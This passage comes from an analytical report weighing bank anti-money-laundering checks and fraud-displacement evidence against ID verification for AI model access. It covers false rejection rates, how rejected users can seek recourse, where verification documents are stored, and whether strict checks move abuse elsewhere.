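Her case matters for AI because US security agencies want AI companies to share information about suspected distillers. Sharing makes it harder for a banned misuser to switch to a rival, but it can also lead every company to reject a legitimate user whom one company wrongly rejected. At present, such a user can often go to another provider.

A single case can't show how common such closures are. National totals of refused and closed accounts would also need careful reading, because they may include abandoned accounts and real fraudsters as well as people like Alida. These groups are hard to separate when a bank won't tell customers why it closed their accounts. It would be more useful to know how many legitimate customers a bank rejected because of its checks, how many of them found another account, and how long it took.

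### When small banks shrink and large ones grow

The Global Findex figures come from survey answers, and the examples of de-risking are mostly individual cases. Ağca and colleagues measured how tougher enforcement affected a whole banking market by studying the American crackdown that began in late 2012. The rules were the same nationwide, but banks in the 573 counties that the US government had designated as centers of drug trafficking could expect more suspicious money and therefore more compliance work. The researchers compared these counties with roughly 2,600 others from 2010 to 2016. If the two groups had been moving in parallel before the crackdown, a gap that opened afterward was probably due to it.

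Small banks cut back in the drug-trafficking counties and large banks expanded, so the total number of branches hardly changed. This shift probably happened because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A bank needs software, lawyers and trained staff whether it has ten thousand customers or ten million. Ağca and colleagues cite an industry estimate that compliance with anti-laundering rules costs small banks 0.83% of their assets and large banks 0.08%, a ratio of about ten to one. A report from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the ratio at eight to one.

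Ağca and colleagues found no significant fall in total lending to small firms or home buyers in the affected counties, relative to the others. Large banks made up for the reduced lending by small banks, mainly through government-backed loans and loans secured on property, even though they lack the personal knowledge of borrowers that small banks often rely on. Relative to other counties, the number of business establishments rose by about 1% and median asking prices for homes by 5%. House prices rose more in the poorer parts of a county, which makes it less likely that criminals were moving their money from banks into expensive property.

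These results are evidence against the assumption that stricter checks always make a community poorer, but they are less reassuring about the individuals affected. The study measured loans, businesses and prices, and a county's total lending can hold steady while a market trader loses her account and a salaried neighbor gets a larger mortgage. Employment and wages at small firms fell, perhaps because the new firms were tiny. Rising house prices also hurt renters. Because the study compares one set of counties with another, it would not detect any harm that fell equally on the whole country.

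The fixed-cost argument probably applies to AI too. A large provider can spread the cost of a verification contractor, an appeals team and legal advice over hundreds of millions of users. A small company that resells model access can't, so strict approval rules for intermediaries, such as OpenAI's, could push users toward the largest firms. The American evidence suggests that this need not reduce the total amount of service, but it may not hold for AI, because a researcher with an unusual project may be harder to assess with a standard form than a borrower with collateral.

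### How Colombian rules hurt honest borrowers

*Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) found much more harm from a 2008 Colombian regulation that required every bank to build a system for detecting laundered money. Banks had these systems working by about early 2010, and prosecutors then began receiving far more laundering cases.

The researchers first looked at deposits. Because drug money can't be observed directly, they measured local trafficking by how much cocaine police had seized in each municipality before the rule. They report in their working paper, the source of the figures below, that deposits grew more slowly in trafficking areas once enforcement began. Each increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely places differ) in exposure to trafficking reduced annual deposit growth by 1.2 percentage points. Before the rule,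 deposits had been growing by 9.5% a year.

They then looked at lending in places with little or no drug trade. Banks move money between branches, so a bank that loses deposits in a trafficking town may have less to lend in a quiet one. They compared banks within the same quiet municipality, which removes most effects of local demand because the banks face the same local economy. Banks that had relied more on deposits from trafficking areas increased their lending more slowly than their competitors, by 9.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

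The researchers matched loans to the accounts of more than 20,000 firms. Small firms that borrowed from the affected banks did worse than similar firms in the same industry and municipality. For each standard deviation of exposure to those banks, their sales fell by 9.3% more and their financial debt by 24.3% more. In the published version, the researchers also used satellite data on lights at night, and concluded that business had not simply moved to other firms or into the informal economy.

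So the rule harmed people who had passed every check and lived far from the drug trade. It partly worked, and banks therefore lost criminal deposits that they had been lending to honest firms. Better document readers or a quicker appeals process could in principle fix false rejections, the usual concern about exclusion, but neither would have helped the Colombian firms, because their banks had less money to lend.

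This mechanism has only a weak parallel in AI. A provider uses revenue from some customers to pay for computers and free accounts that others use, but it doesn't lend one user's money to another. Resellers and distillers can be large customers, so a provider that removed them might have to raise prices or cut its free tier, though it might also free up scarce computing capacity for everyone else. There is no reason to expect an effect nearly as large as Colombia's.

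The two studies' findings on credit differ partly because the shocks were different. In the United States, large banks had the money to replace small banks' lending, and deposits grew in the counties most exposed to trafficking. In Colombia, some banks lost deposits and other lenders didn't make up for the lost lending. By analogy, the damage from a strict AI check depends on what else is available to the people it turns away, which a provider can't learn from its own refusal rate.

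### Did the checks reduce money laundering?

In the most thorough assessment of what the global controls have achieved, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Maryland Today reports that there has been no such progress since 1989 and that the authorities ultimately recover less than 5% of the criminal money. Nazzari and Reuter have no precise estimate of the system's cost, but they put it in the hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide.

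Sharman, who heard Nazzari and Reuter's paper discussed in January 2025, describes its tone as guarded pessimism. Nazzari and Reuter accept that the data are too poor for more than a tentative verdict. Part of their explanation is that laundering is often simple or unnecessary. Drug dealers are paid in cash, buy more drugs with it and live on the rest, so much of the money never has to pass a bank's checks.

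Jeremy Weil, then vice-president of the FATF, responded at the same meeting that the system was still developing. He argued that early rounds of country evaluations had looked mainly at whether governments had adopted the right laws, and that the next round would put far more emphasis on whether those laws worked. This promise of future change is weak evidence about how the system performed over the previous 35 years.

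A stronger objection is that nobody knows how much laundering there would have been without the controls. Criminals deterred by the paperwork leave no trace, and laundering could have stayed level while the opportunities for it multiplied. The lack of evidence of a decline is therefore equally compatible with the controls preventing a good deal of crime and with their preventing none, and their defenders have had more than three decades to find out which.

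If checks make laundering harder, professional launderers should charge more. Shearer cites research that puts their median fee at only 8 to 9%. At that rate, a trafficker pays about $85,000 to launder $1 million, far more than an honest customer pays to move money but probably not enough to make anyone give up the drug trade. Nazzari and Reuter found no sign that laundering has become more expensive. AI providers could similarly track the black-market price of a verified account. A rising price would suggest that the checks were having some effect, even if nobody could count the misusers they had deterred.

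The best evidence that a rule kept dirty money out of banks comes from Colombia. To test whether traffickers had just moved their deposits to other towns, Slutzky and colleagues looked at Colombian residents' holdings abroad. After enforcement began, holdings in places with a high risk of laundering, such as Jersey and Luxembourg, fell by about 37% relative to those in other countries. This suggests that less drug money was flowing through the banking system as a whole, although traffickers may have switched to cash or other routes outside the banks.

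There is less evidence that strict checks reduced the crimes that generated the money. Slutzky and colleagues found that Colombia's anti-laundering efforts had no discernible effect on drug production and trafficking, and the country could produce an estimated 1,379 metric tons of cocaine in 2017, 31% more than the year before. In the United States, Ağca and colleagues found no noticeable change in recorded crimes such as murder, robbery and theft after the 2012 crackdown. Bank checks affect other crimes more directly, so the American result is weak evidence either way.

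### What investigators got out of it

The clearest benefit is to law enforcement. Nazzari and Reuter conclude that the system helps the authorities pursue criminal enterprises. In the United States, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's summary, reports from banks and casinos often support investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers by adding details or corroborating what investigators already suspect.

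Most reports don't help a criminal investigation. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* cites a study of Italian reports from 2009 to 2021, which found that one in 16 added relevant information to an ongoing criminal case and one in 99 led to a new investigation. Whether this is a poor return depends on the burden each report imposes and how serious the cases were. A police tip line with the same record might seem quite useful, but a bank that reports a customer may also close their account while the police decide whether to investigate.

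More reports of suspicious transactions don't seem to bring a proportional increase in convictions. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead* (2025) compared the number of reports with convictions for money laundering in European Union countries, using statistical models that allow for lasting differences between countries. According to RUSI's summary, each additional report had less effect as the volume rose. This is a correlation, so it may partly reflect prosecutors who had no time to pursue more cases. Banks also have a reason to file reports they don't believe in, since they can be penalized for missing a launderer but rarely for wasting investigators' time.

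The American study shows how hard such numbers are to interpret. After 2012, suspicious activity reports rose disproportionately in the counties where large banks were expanding. Ağca and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't separate: large banks were better at finding laundering, they were filing more reports to protect themselves, or they were doing more business with criminals. A rise in the accounts an AI provider bans could similarly mean that it is detecting misuse better, banning more users to protect itself, or serving more people who misuse its models.

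The timing of the reports also limits their value. In Britain, a bank can ask the authorities for consent before it moves suspicious money. Shearer notes that banks do so in less than 7% of their reports, so in most cases the money has already gone. He estimates that British financial firms spend £38.3 billion a year on compliance, while the authorities denied suspected criminals £360 million of assets in 2024–25. Firms therefore spend about £106 for every £1 denied. This ratio exaggerates the waste, because seizing assets is only one of the benefits and the system may also deter crime. But the National Crime Agency thinks hundreds of billions of pounds may be laundered through or within Britain each year. Even if the total were £100 billion, £360 million would be less than 0.4% of that.

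### Did strict checks fail, or did banks fail to apply them?

A defender of identity checks could accept all these figures and blame the banks. Almost every large American and Western European bank has paid a fine over money laundering. TD Bank agreed to pay $3 billion after letting criminal networks move $670 billion through its accounts over several years. The United States pressed other countries to adopt strict controls but exempted its own lawyers and real estate agents. On this view, banking shows the results of checks that are applied strictly to a refugee sending $200 home but loosely to a profitable criminal network.

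This argument has considerable merit, but it helps the defenders less than it seems to. Banks earn money from the customers whom the law tells them to refuse, so uneven enforcement is to be expected. In a 2022 survey that RUSI cites, 79% of senior compliance managers said their firms regularly chose to incur fines. The survey came from ComplyAdvantage, which sells compliance software, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A research review mentioned by the Global Anticorruption Blog found that fines for breaking the rules have, if anything, slightly raised banks' share prices.

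AI providers' incentive to stop misuse depends on whom it harms. Distillation hurts the provider directly, so Anthropic and OpenAI have good commercial reasons to look for it even in accounts that pay full price. With spam, fraud or biological misuse, most of the harm falls on other people, and the provider keeps the subscription fee. Concern for its reputation and the threat of lawsuits give it some reason to act, but banks had those reasons too.

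The banking evidence also concerns a whole system of identity checks, transaction monitoring, reports and prosecutions, and none of these studies isolates what the identity checks contributed. On this evidence, decades of strict and expensive controls have given investigators useful information and kept some drug money out of Colombian banks, but have produced no visible fall in laundering worldwide. A provider that copies only the document check, without a public authority to receive its reports, shouldn't assume it will get even the investigative benefit.

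## Whom do AI access checks turn away, and what recourse do they have?

AI access checks are too new for there to be a survey of the people they turn away, like the World Bank's survey of people without bank accounts. The providers' rules show where a legitimate user can drop out, and US government tests show how often similar software wrongly rejects people. Forum complaints illustrate what happens after a rejection, but not how common any problem is.

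### People from the wrong country

Developers who live in a country the provider doesn't serve can't get access, whatever documents they submit. Meduza notes that Anthropic's regional rules also bar employees of companies registered in an unsupported region such as Russia, even if they work in a supported country such as Germany.

Emigrants are in a less certain position. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from users who said Anthropic banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. One was living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic said that automated systems had found many signs of violations and that staff had confirmed them. The letter didn't identify the violations.

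Anthropic's policy doesn't mention citizenship, and the company had not commented on the complaints by late October. The passports may not have been the reason for the bans. Anthropic can ban accounts created from an unsupported location, so someone who signed up in Moscow and later emigrated could have broken the rules before leaving. Anthropic may also have suspected some of these accounts before it asked for ID. But users can't correct a mistake if they don't know what Anthropic thinks they did. According to the complaints, the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere, which would put recent migrants most at risk.

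Sanctions screening could also delay or turn away legitimate users who share a name with somebody on a list. OpenAI has used Persona to compare new sign-ups with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, with manual review as needed, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*.

### Papers that don't qualify

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital IDs and temporary paper IDs, so a person waiting for a replacement card may have nothing to show. They also refuse expired documents, which is a serious obstacle for a refugee who can't safely ask their own government for a new passport. Many migrants could use a residence permit or an employment authorization card with OpenAI. Anthropic's June 2026 help page didn't list either document, but it listed only common examples. Students without a passport or driver's license may have to pay for an official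 ID, because neither company accepts a university card.

Even a valid document can fail because of the language it is printed in. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer described using a Taiwanese national ID, printed in Chinese, for an account in English. The system reported an "Identity Mismatch" and locked the form. The developer then changed the account profile to match the English name on their passport, but had no way to submit the passport. OpenAI lists details that don't match the account among the common reasons for failure, so people whose names have several English spellings may be more likely to be turned away.

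### Groups without official records

To verify a business, OpenAI asks for the organization's legal name exactly as it appears in official records. It may also ask for a tax or registration number and evidence that the applicant can act for the organization. A small volunteer-run charity, an open-source project or a student society may have none of these. Independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them, which may also hurt their chances of getting special access to security tools.

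OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, which is hardest on people with several roles. A freelance developer who has verified their own account can't also verify the charity where they volunteer. The charity then needs another member who has a suitable ID and is willing to submit it. OpenAI warns that multiple verification attempts may lead to a block, so anyone who tries twice risks losing access.

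One person's failed identity check can also affect their colleagues. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a business complained that after one failed attempt, none of its account owners could verify the organization, including those who had not taken part.

### How often does the software reject the right person?

The most useful measurements come from a US General Services Administration (GSA) study of whether remote identity checks would keep people from public services. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports how five commercial systems performed on 3,991 people in the United States. Participants used their own phones to photograph their ID and face, and repeated the process for each system. The researchers counted a rejection at any step, whether the software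 failed to read the document, match the face or confirm that a live person was present.

| System (code name) | Legitimate users rejected | Groups outside the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, with fewer rejections |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, with more rejections |
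| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

The researchers estimated the expected range by repeatedly resampling the results and measuring how far a group's rate could stray from the system's average by chance. For Dingo, the range was 10.3% to 21.3%, so the two groups above it had rejection rates at least a third higher than Dingo's average.

The lack of a significant gap in the other systems is only weak reassurance, because the darkest-skinned group had just 576 members and a real difference could be hard to distinguish from chance. The group's rejection rate also came close to the upper limit in three of the other four systems. Earlier tests found similar gaps. FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has ‘disproportionately high’ false rejection rates* reported problems for African Americans in major commercial products. Defense Daily's *NIST Study Finds Demographics Make a Difference in Face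 Recognition Algorithms* reported a 2019 finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that accuracy varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth.

Rejection rates differed more between systems than between these groups, with Hedgehog rejecting five times as many people as Marmot. But if 950 legitimate applicants completed a check as accurate as Marmot, it would still reject about 100 of them on the first attempt.

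Retries could let many of those 100 pass. GSA's participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad photo. If each attempt failed independently, a second try would cut the failure rate from 10.5% to about 1%. But a worn card or a poor camera will often cause the same failure again. If half of the failures had such lasting causes (a made-up figure for illustration), about 5% of legitimate applicants would fail however often they tried.

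Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check and suggests better lighting or a different ID, but OpenAI allows retries only in some cases. A user named ryanlldridge said on OpenAI's forum that they had photographed an ID on a screen, not realizing this would fail, and then couldn't apply again with the physical card.

GSA's study may understate the problem because it left out participants who dropped out partway, and they may have been less comfortable with the technology. It also didn't report how well each system caught fraud, so it's unclear whether Marmot, which rejected fewer legitimate users, also admitted more impostors.

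The study also doesn't show how often OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks reject people. It kept the vendors it tested anonymous, but Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that a 2023 privacy assessment for the project named six vendors, and Persona was not among them. Data collection ended in April 2024, and the software may have improved since.

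Many false rejections result from poor photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that bad lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and that a camera at the wrong height captures a very tall or short person at an angle. Applicants can move a phone or turn on a lamp, but they can't easily replace an old camera. GSA planned to examine whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections. If they do, students and developers in poorer countries could be disadvantaged even when their documents are in order.

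Face software can also mistake one person for another, and the rate of these false matches still differs by group. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that one system's rate on real photos was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for White faces. For each of seven openly available systems, the highest group's rate was between 2.8 and 3.6 times the lowest group's. The tests covered software for forensic work, so the exact ratios may not apply to sign-up checks. A false match usually helps an impostor, but it could also harm a legitimate user. If a thief passed OpenAI's check with a stolen ID, the limit of one account per person could prevent the ID's real owner from verifying.

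### People who never finish

Some people could pass a check but won't take it. 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* described a ChatGPT prompt in June 2026 that required a live video of the user turning their head and blinking. One commenter compared it to opening a bank account, and another suggested switching to a model that runs on the user's own computer. People who ask a chatbot about an illness or a hostile government have more to lose if the provider knows their legal name. Someone with facial paralysis, by contrast, might be willing to take the check but unable to follow the video instructions.

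Others object to the company that handles the images. The Next Web reported that Discord, a chat platform, chose Persona to run age checks in February 2026 and then backed out after users objected to Persona's ties to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

No AI provider appears to publish how many users it asks for ID, or how many pass, fail or abandon the check. When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June, its spokesperson didn't disclose how many flagged users would face a check, according to IT之家's *Anthropic更新隐私政策* (2026), a Chinese-language report.

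Anthropic does publish how many accounts it bans for all reasons combined. The total rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
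| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in the latest period. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them, or the people it had wrongly banned may have become more likely to appeal. If the latest rate applied to all 11.4 million bans, 1.2 million would have been wrong. That estimate is probably far too high, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. The 42,000 overturned bans probably undercount the mistakes, because some wrongly banned users will not have appealed. It isn't known how many of these bans followed an ID check.

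European reporting rules haven't filled this gap. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers content moderation in only some features of Claude.ai, and its reporting period ended in December 2025, before the document checks began.

Without these rates, outsiders can't tell whether a check loses 2% of legitimate users or 20%, whether migrants fail more often than citizens, or whether a rule change made matters worse. Refusal rates alone could mislead. If two providers each refuse 3% of the people they ask for ID, but 5% give up at one and 30% at the other, their refusal rates would make them look equally strict.

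### What a refused user can do

OpenAI offers very little help to API customers who fail its check. Its help page says that results "cannot be manually overridden" and that no further details about a decision are available. Applicants can retry or appeal only if their notice gives them that option. A more general page, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, says there are no exceptions but that people who have trouble with the process can get in touch. The developer with the Taiwanese ID got in touch and received what appeared to be automated replies about the general ID requirements. But the harm is limited, because customers who fail keep the access they already had.

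Anthropic lets users who have run out of verification attempts request a staff review through an online form. Banned users can appeal, but must log in to the banned account to do so. Neither option guarantees a useful answer. One user, whom Anthropic blocked after they uploaded a Russian passport, said in an X post reported by Meduza that their appeal had failed and they could only export their old chats.

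According to SC Media, Anthropic also presents the ID check itself as recourse for users with flagged accounts. A passport can settle some suspicions, such as that the user is under 18 or has invented an identity, but it can't show that a question about a virus was innocent. A user wrongly flagged for that question has to submit a face scan and still depends on someone's judgment of the conversation. The offer is better than an immediate ban, but it doesn't help people without an acceptable ID.

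Data protection law gives some people stronger rights, at least on paper. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then demand human intervention, contest the result, and ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

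It is debatable whether losing access to an AI model affects a user significantly enough to give them a right to human intervention. Losing a chatbot used for recipes is hardly a significant effect, but a freelancer who can't finish paid work without a particular model has a better argument. If software alone made the decision, OpenAI's refusal to override results manually would be hard to reconcile with the freelancer's right.

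Banking rules are more specific. Under a 2014 EU directive, a bank that refuses someone a basic payment account must normally give the specific reason in writing, free of charge, and explain how to complain. It can withhold the reason if disclosing it would conflict with national security, public policy or the rules against money laundering. In the United States, a bank that rejects an applicant because of a screening agency's report must name the agency, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report. Enforcing these rights can be slow. Alida, the Maryland retiree whose bank closed her account after an identity theft, needed a lawyer and 16 months to clear her name.

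AI providers have a good reason to keep some explanations for rejections secret, because a forger who learns which detail gave them away can fix it. That reason doesn't apply to clerical failures. OpenAI already publishes a list of common ones, such as blurry photos and mismatched names, so telling applicants which one applied would help honest people correct it while revealing little to forgers. AI providers could follow the European banking rule and give specific reasons by default, with an exception for suspected fraud.

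### Where the documents go

Applicants who pass also give up some privacy, because somebody now holds their documents. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep the images, but it didn't give a period on its June help page. On that page, Anthropic promised to use verification data only to confirm who users are, but it also allowed Persona to use the data to improve its own fraud prevention. Anthropic keeps a record of the result, such as whether the user is old enough, according to IT之家. OpenAI doesn't say on its API verification page who stores the images or for how long.

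GSA set a much stricter limit for its study, requiring the verification companies to delete all data from their systems within 24 hours of each transaction, although GSA kept its own copies for research. An AI provider that deleted images that quickly could not re-examine them during a later appeal or give investigators a copy of the passport. It could still keep the name and the result of the check, which would remain useful for much of the work of tracing misuse and leave less for a thief to steal.

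Illinois has one of the strongest US laws on face data. Companies that collect this data without valid consent face penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, according to The Next Web, and Facebook settled a class action under the law for $650 million in 2021. The law also requires companies to publish a retention schedule and to destroy the data within three years of a person's last contact with them, or sooner if they no longer need it.

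In a security incident involving Persona, roughly 2,500 files were accessible on a US government-authorized system. The Next Web notes that the files' scope and sensitivity remain unclear, so we can't conclude from the incident that anyone's ID leaked.

Breaches at other services have exposed such images. In July 2025, a breach at Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date, exposed about 13,000 selfies and ID photos that users had submitted for verification. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' government ID photos from a customer service contractor that used them to review age appeals. An AI provider that invites refused users to send more documents also creates a collection that attackers could steal, unless it deletes the documents once it has decided the appeal.

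## Do strict checks reduce abuse or move it elsewhere?

Turning away legitimate users is worthwhile only if the check also prevents harm. A provider can't tell from its own records whether a check prevents harm, because they show which accounts it refused or closed but rarely what the people behind them did afterward.

People blocked by strict checks can continue their abuse in four main ways. They can work from somewhere else, for instance by opening an account through a country where the provider asks for less identification. They can steal a verified account instead of registering one. They can choose an easier target, so a thief who can't get a model's help to break into a bank may instead attack a dental practice with worse security. Or they can sign up with a rival provider that doesn't ask for a passport.

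The displacement share measures harm rather than people, so it can be high even when most of the people blocked give up. Suppose a check blocks ten fraudsters (all the figures here are invented). Nine are amateurs who would each have stolen $1,000 with the model's help, and they all give up. The tenth is a professional who would have stolen $91,000, but who moves to a rival's weaker model and steals $70,000. Together the ten would have stolen $100,000, and $70,000 is still stolen, so the share is 0.7. The professional steals $21,000 less with the weaker model, which is a bigger reduction than the $9,000 from stopping all nine amateurs. If the professional had found a more lucrative method while looking for a new provider, the share could have exceeded 1.

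### Telling displacement from coincidence

Suppose one provider introduces ID checks in March and a rival finds 30% more scam accounts in April. The scammers may have moved to the rival, but the rival may also have released a better model that month or improved its detection, or scams may have risen across all providers.

To separate these explanations, a researcher needs counts of abuse at both providers from well before March, to see whether the rival's rise had already begun. They also need a comparison group, such as countries where the first provider didn't introduce the check. If scams at the rival rose just as fast there, the check probably wasn't the cause. The researcher must compare the fall and the rise as numbers of scams rather than percentages, because a 50% fall at a large provider can represent many more scams than a 50% rise at a small one.

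Displacement is easy to miss when blocked misusers move to many different services. If 1,000 of them spread evenly over 50 services, each service gains only 20, which normal monthly variation could hide. A study that looks at only one or two obvious alternatives will then find no displacement, even if every misuser carried on.

### What happened after Caribbean havens tightened their rules

In *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) tried to trace dirty money from one route to another. They studied seven Caribbean jurisdictions that tightened controls on laundering through banks and offshore companies after inspections by the FATF's regional counterpart. To determine when the controls tightened, they scored each jurisdiction's compliance with 49 recommendations from the inspectors' reports. Most of the tightening came in 2009, when Bermuda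 and the Cayman Islands, which had 94% of the region's recorded links to the United States, began to enforce new rules.

To find out which parts of the United States had used these havens, the researchers used the Panama Papers and three other leaks of offshore records published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. For each US county, they counted the links between local addresses and Caribbean companies or trusts created by 2004. Counties with more links were more exposed to the new rules. The researchers compared more and less exposed counties in the same state from 2005 to 2015.

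Before 2009, growth in the number of businesses did not differ significantly between the two kinds of county. Afterward, a county with one standard deviation more exposure lost about 3% of its offshore links and gained about 0.6% more business establishments. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, a summary of the revised study, puts the national effect at roughly 47,000 additional firms worth about $14 billion. The $14 billion is about 10% of the annual US market for illegal drugs, according to Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025), though this compares the value of firms with a year's sales.

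Stricter money laundering rules in offshore centers such as Bermuda can lead criminals to buy front companies elsewhere, such as florists in Florida. In the researchers' model, a criminal chooses between sending money offshore, where each dirty dollar might come back as 75 clean cents, and buying a front company, which mixes dirty money with its takings. Stricter offshore rules cut the 75 cents, perhaps to 60. Front companies get riskier as criminals buy more of them, since a town with too many empty restaurants attracts attention, so criminals move only part of their money into them. They still end up with less clean money than before. Peri compares the result to "squeezing a balloon" in CU Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations*. The comparison is a little misleading because it suggests that the total amount of clean money stays the same.

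Much of the extra growth appeared to come from front companies. It was strongest in trades that officials consider vulnerable to laundering, many of them cash-heavy, such as convenience stores, restaurants and parking garages. The effect on newly created establishments was three times the effect on the total. The new firms had few workers and, according to RFBerlin, unusually high revenue per worker. The effect was about twice as large in drug-trafficking counties as elsewhere. Cash purchases also made up a growing share of property sales in exposed counties, which is consistent with laundering because launderers have cash to place and don't need a mortgage.

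This evidence is indirect. Colella and colleagues didn't identify any individual launderer who moved money from a Caribbean account into a local business, and some of the new firms were surely honest. Counties with many offshore links tend to be big cities and financial centers, which may have recovered differently from the recession under way in 2009. The researchers adjusted for differences in income, population and unemployment, but such adjustments are never complete. They also tested whether companies were simply bringing money home because a tax haven had become less attractive, and found that investment by publicly listed companies, which are less likely to launder money, didn't rise in the exposed counties.

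The American crackdown of late 2012 also raised the number of businesses in drug-trafficking counties, so it may have contributed to the growth in the later years. It can't explain all of it, because the growth Colella and colleagues found began three years earlier.

The study is good evidence that some laundering moved, but even if every extra firm was a front, it doesn't show whether the firms took in a tenth of the blocked money or nearly all of it. Working that out would require knowing how much dirty money stopped flowing through the Caribbean and how much of it the new firms laundered. The $14 billion is an estimate of what the firms were worth, at about $300,000 each. The Colombian evidence is a reason not to assume the worst, since residents' holdings in risky havens fell when Colombia's own banks became stricter.

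### Card chips, passcodes and the move to scams

Payment fraud is easier to use as evidence than laundering because banks count the losses. The table's figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the British banking association. The totals also include fraud on cheques and remote banking.

| UK losses, £ million | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
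| Card fraud online, by phone or by mail | 432.3 | 452.6 | 423.5 |
| All card fraud | 618.1 | 574.2 | 594.9 |
| Scams in which the victim makes the payment | No comparable figure | 420.7 | 576.4 |
| All payment fraud | No comparable figure | 1,204.6 | 1,279.8 |

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes copied data useless in a shop with a chip reader. UK Finance credits chips for the decline in counterfeit fraud since 2008. It adds that criminals now typically use counterfeit cards in countries that haven't yet upgraded to chips, a clear case of fraud moving elsewhere.

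Chip cards may have driven fraudsters from shops to the internet, where a card number is enough, but online shopping was growing anyway and would have attracted thieves with or without chips. Remote purchases already accounted for 70% of UK card losses by 2016, which fits both explanations. The annual figures start years after British banks introduced chips, so they can't show whether total losses fell when the chips arrived. Between 2016 and 2025, counterfeit losses fell by £32 million and remote-purchase losses by £9 million, so in those years the money lost to counterfeiting didn't reappear as larger online losses.

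Banks then tightened checks on remote purchases too. Customers may now have to approve a payment with a second proof of identity, often a one-time code sent to their phone. Criminals responded by tricking people into reading out the code. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of remote-purchase fraud cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, but the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Total card losses were only 4% lower in 2025 than in 2016, but people were spending much more on cards, so losses as a share of spending fell by about a third. The security measures therefore probably prevented fraud.

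Total losses rose by 6% between 2020, the first year with comparable figures for scams, and 2025, but fell after adjusting for inflation. Losses from fraud without the account holder's permission fell by £80 million, while losses from scams in which the victim makes the payment grew by £156 million. If criminals whom banks had blocked elsewhere caused all of that growth, the displacement share would be almost 2, which is hard to believe. Two-thirds of these scams begin online, and the spread of fake investment advertisements would have produced more victims whatever banks did about cards. Investment and romance scams can also take years to come to light, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 date from earlier.

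The shift between types of scam is more informative. In some scams, the victim means to pay their solicitor or the tax office and a criminal diverts the money. Banks can interrupt these by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. Losses from these scams fell from more than £210 million in 2020, over half of all scam losses, to £139 million in 2025. In other scams, the victim knowingly pays the criminal for something that doesn't exist, such as an investment or a puppy. The name matches, the victim ignores the warnings, and losses roughly doubled or more over the same period, to £437 million. Nobody has shown that the same criminals switched from one type to the other. But a name check can't help when the criminal's account name is correct, just as an identity check can't help when a misuser verifies with a genuine passport.

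In 2020, the European Union began requiring a second proof of identity for many electronic payments. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts total fraud across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024, up by almost a quarter from €3.4 billion two years earlier. Fraud stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, which suggests that it grew roughly in line with the amount of money moving. The figures begin after the rule took effect, so they include no earlier total for comparison.

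Comparisons between payments give better evidence that the rule worked. Card payments with the second step had less fraud than those without it. Card fraud was also 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require the step. Fraudsters may be targeting the unprotected payments, or those payments may always have been riskier. Without figures from before 2020, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from fraud that moved there.

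Bank transfer fraud has shifted toward tricking people, as in Britain. Payment Expert (2025), a trade publication, reports that manipulation of the payer made up more than half of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, a sharp rise from 2023. The European Banking Authority found that customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud that year, mainly because of such scams. Displacement can therefore change who bears the losses. Banks usually refund customers for fraud with stolen cards, so if a criminal switches from stolen cards to tricking people into sending transfers, the bank's losses may fall while its customers' losses rise.

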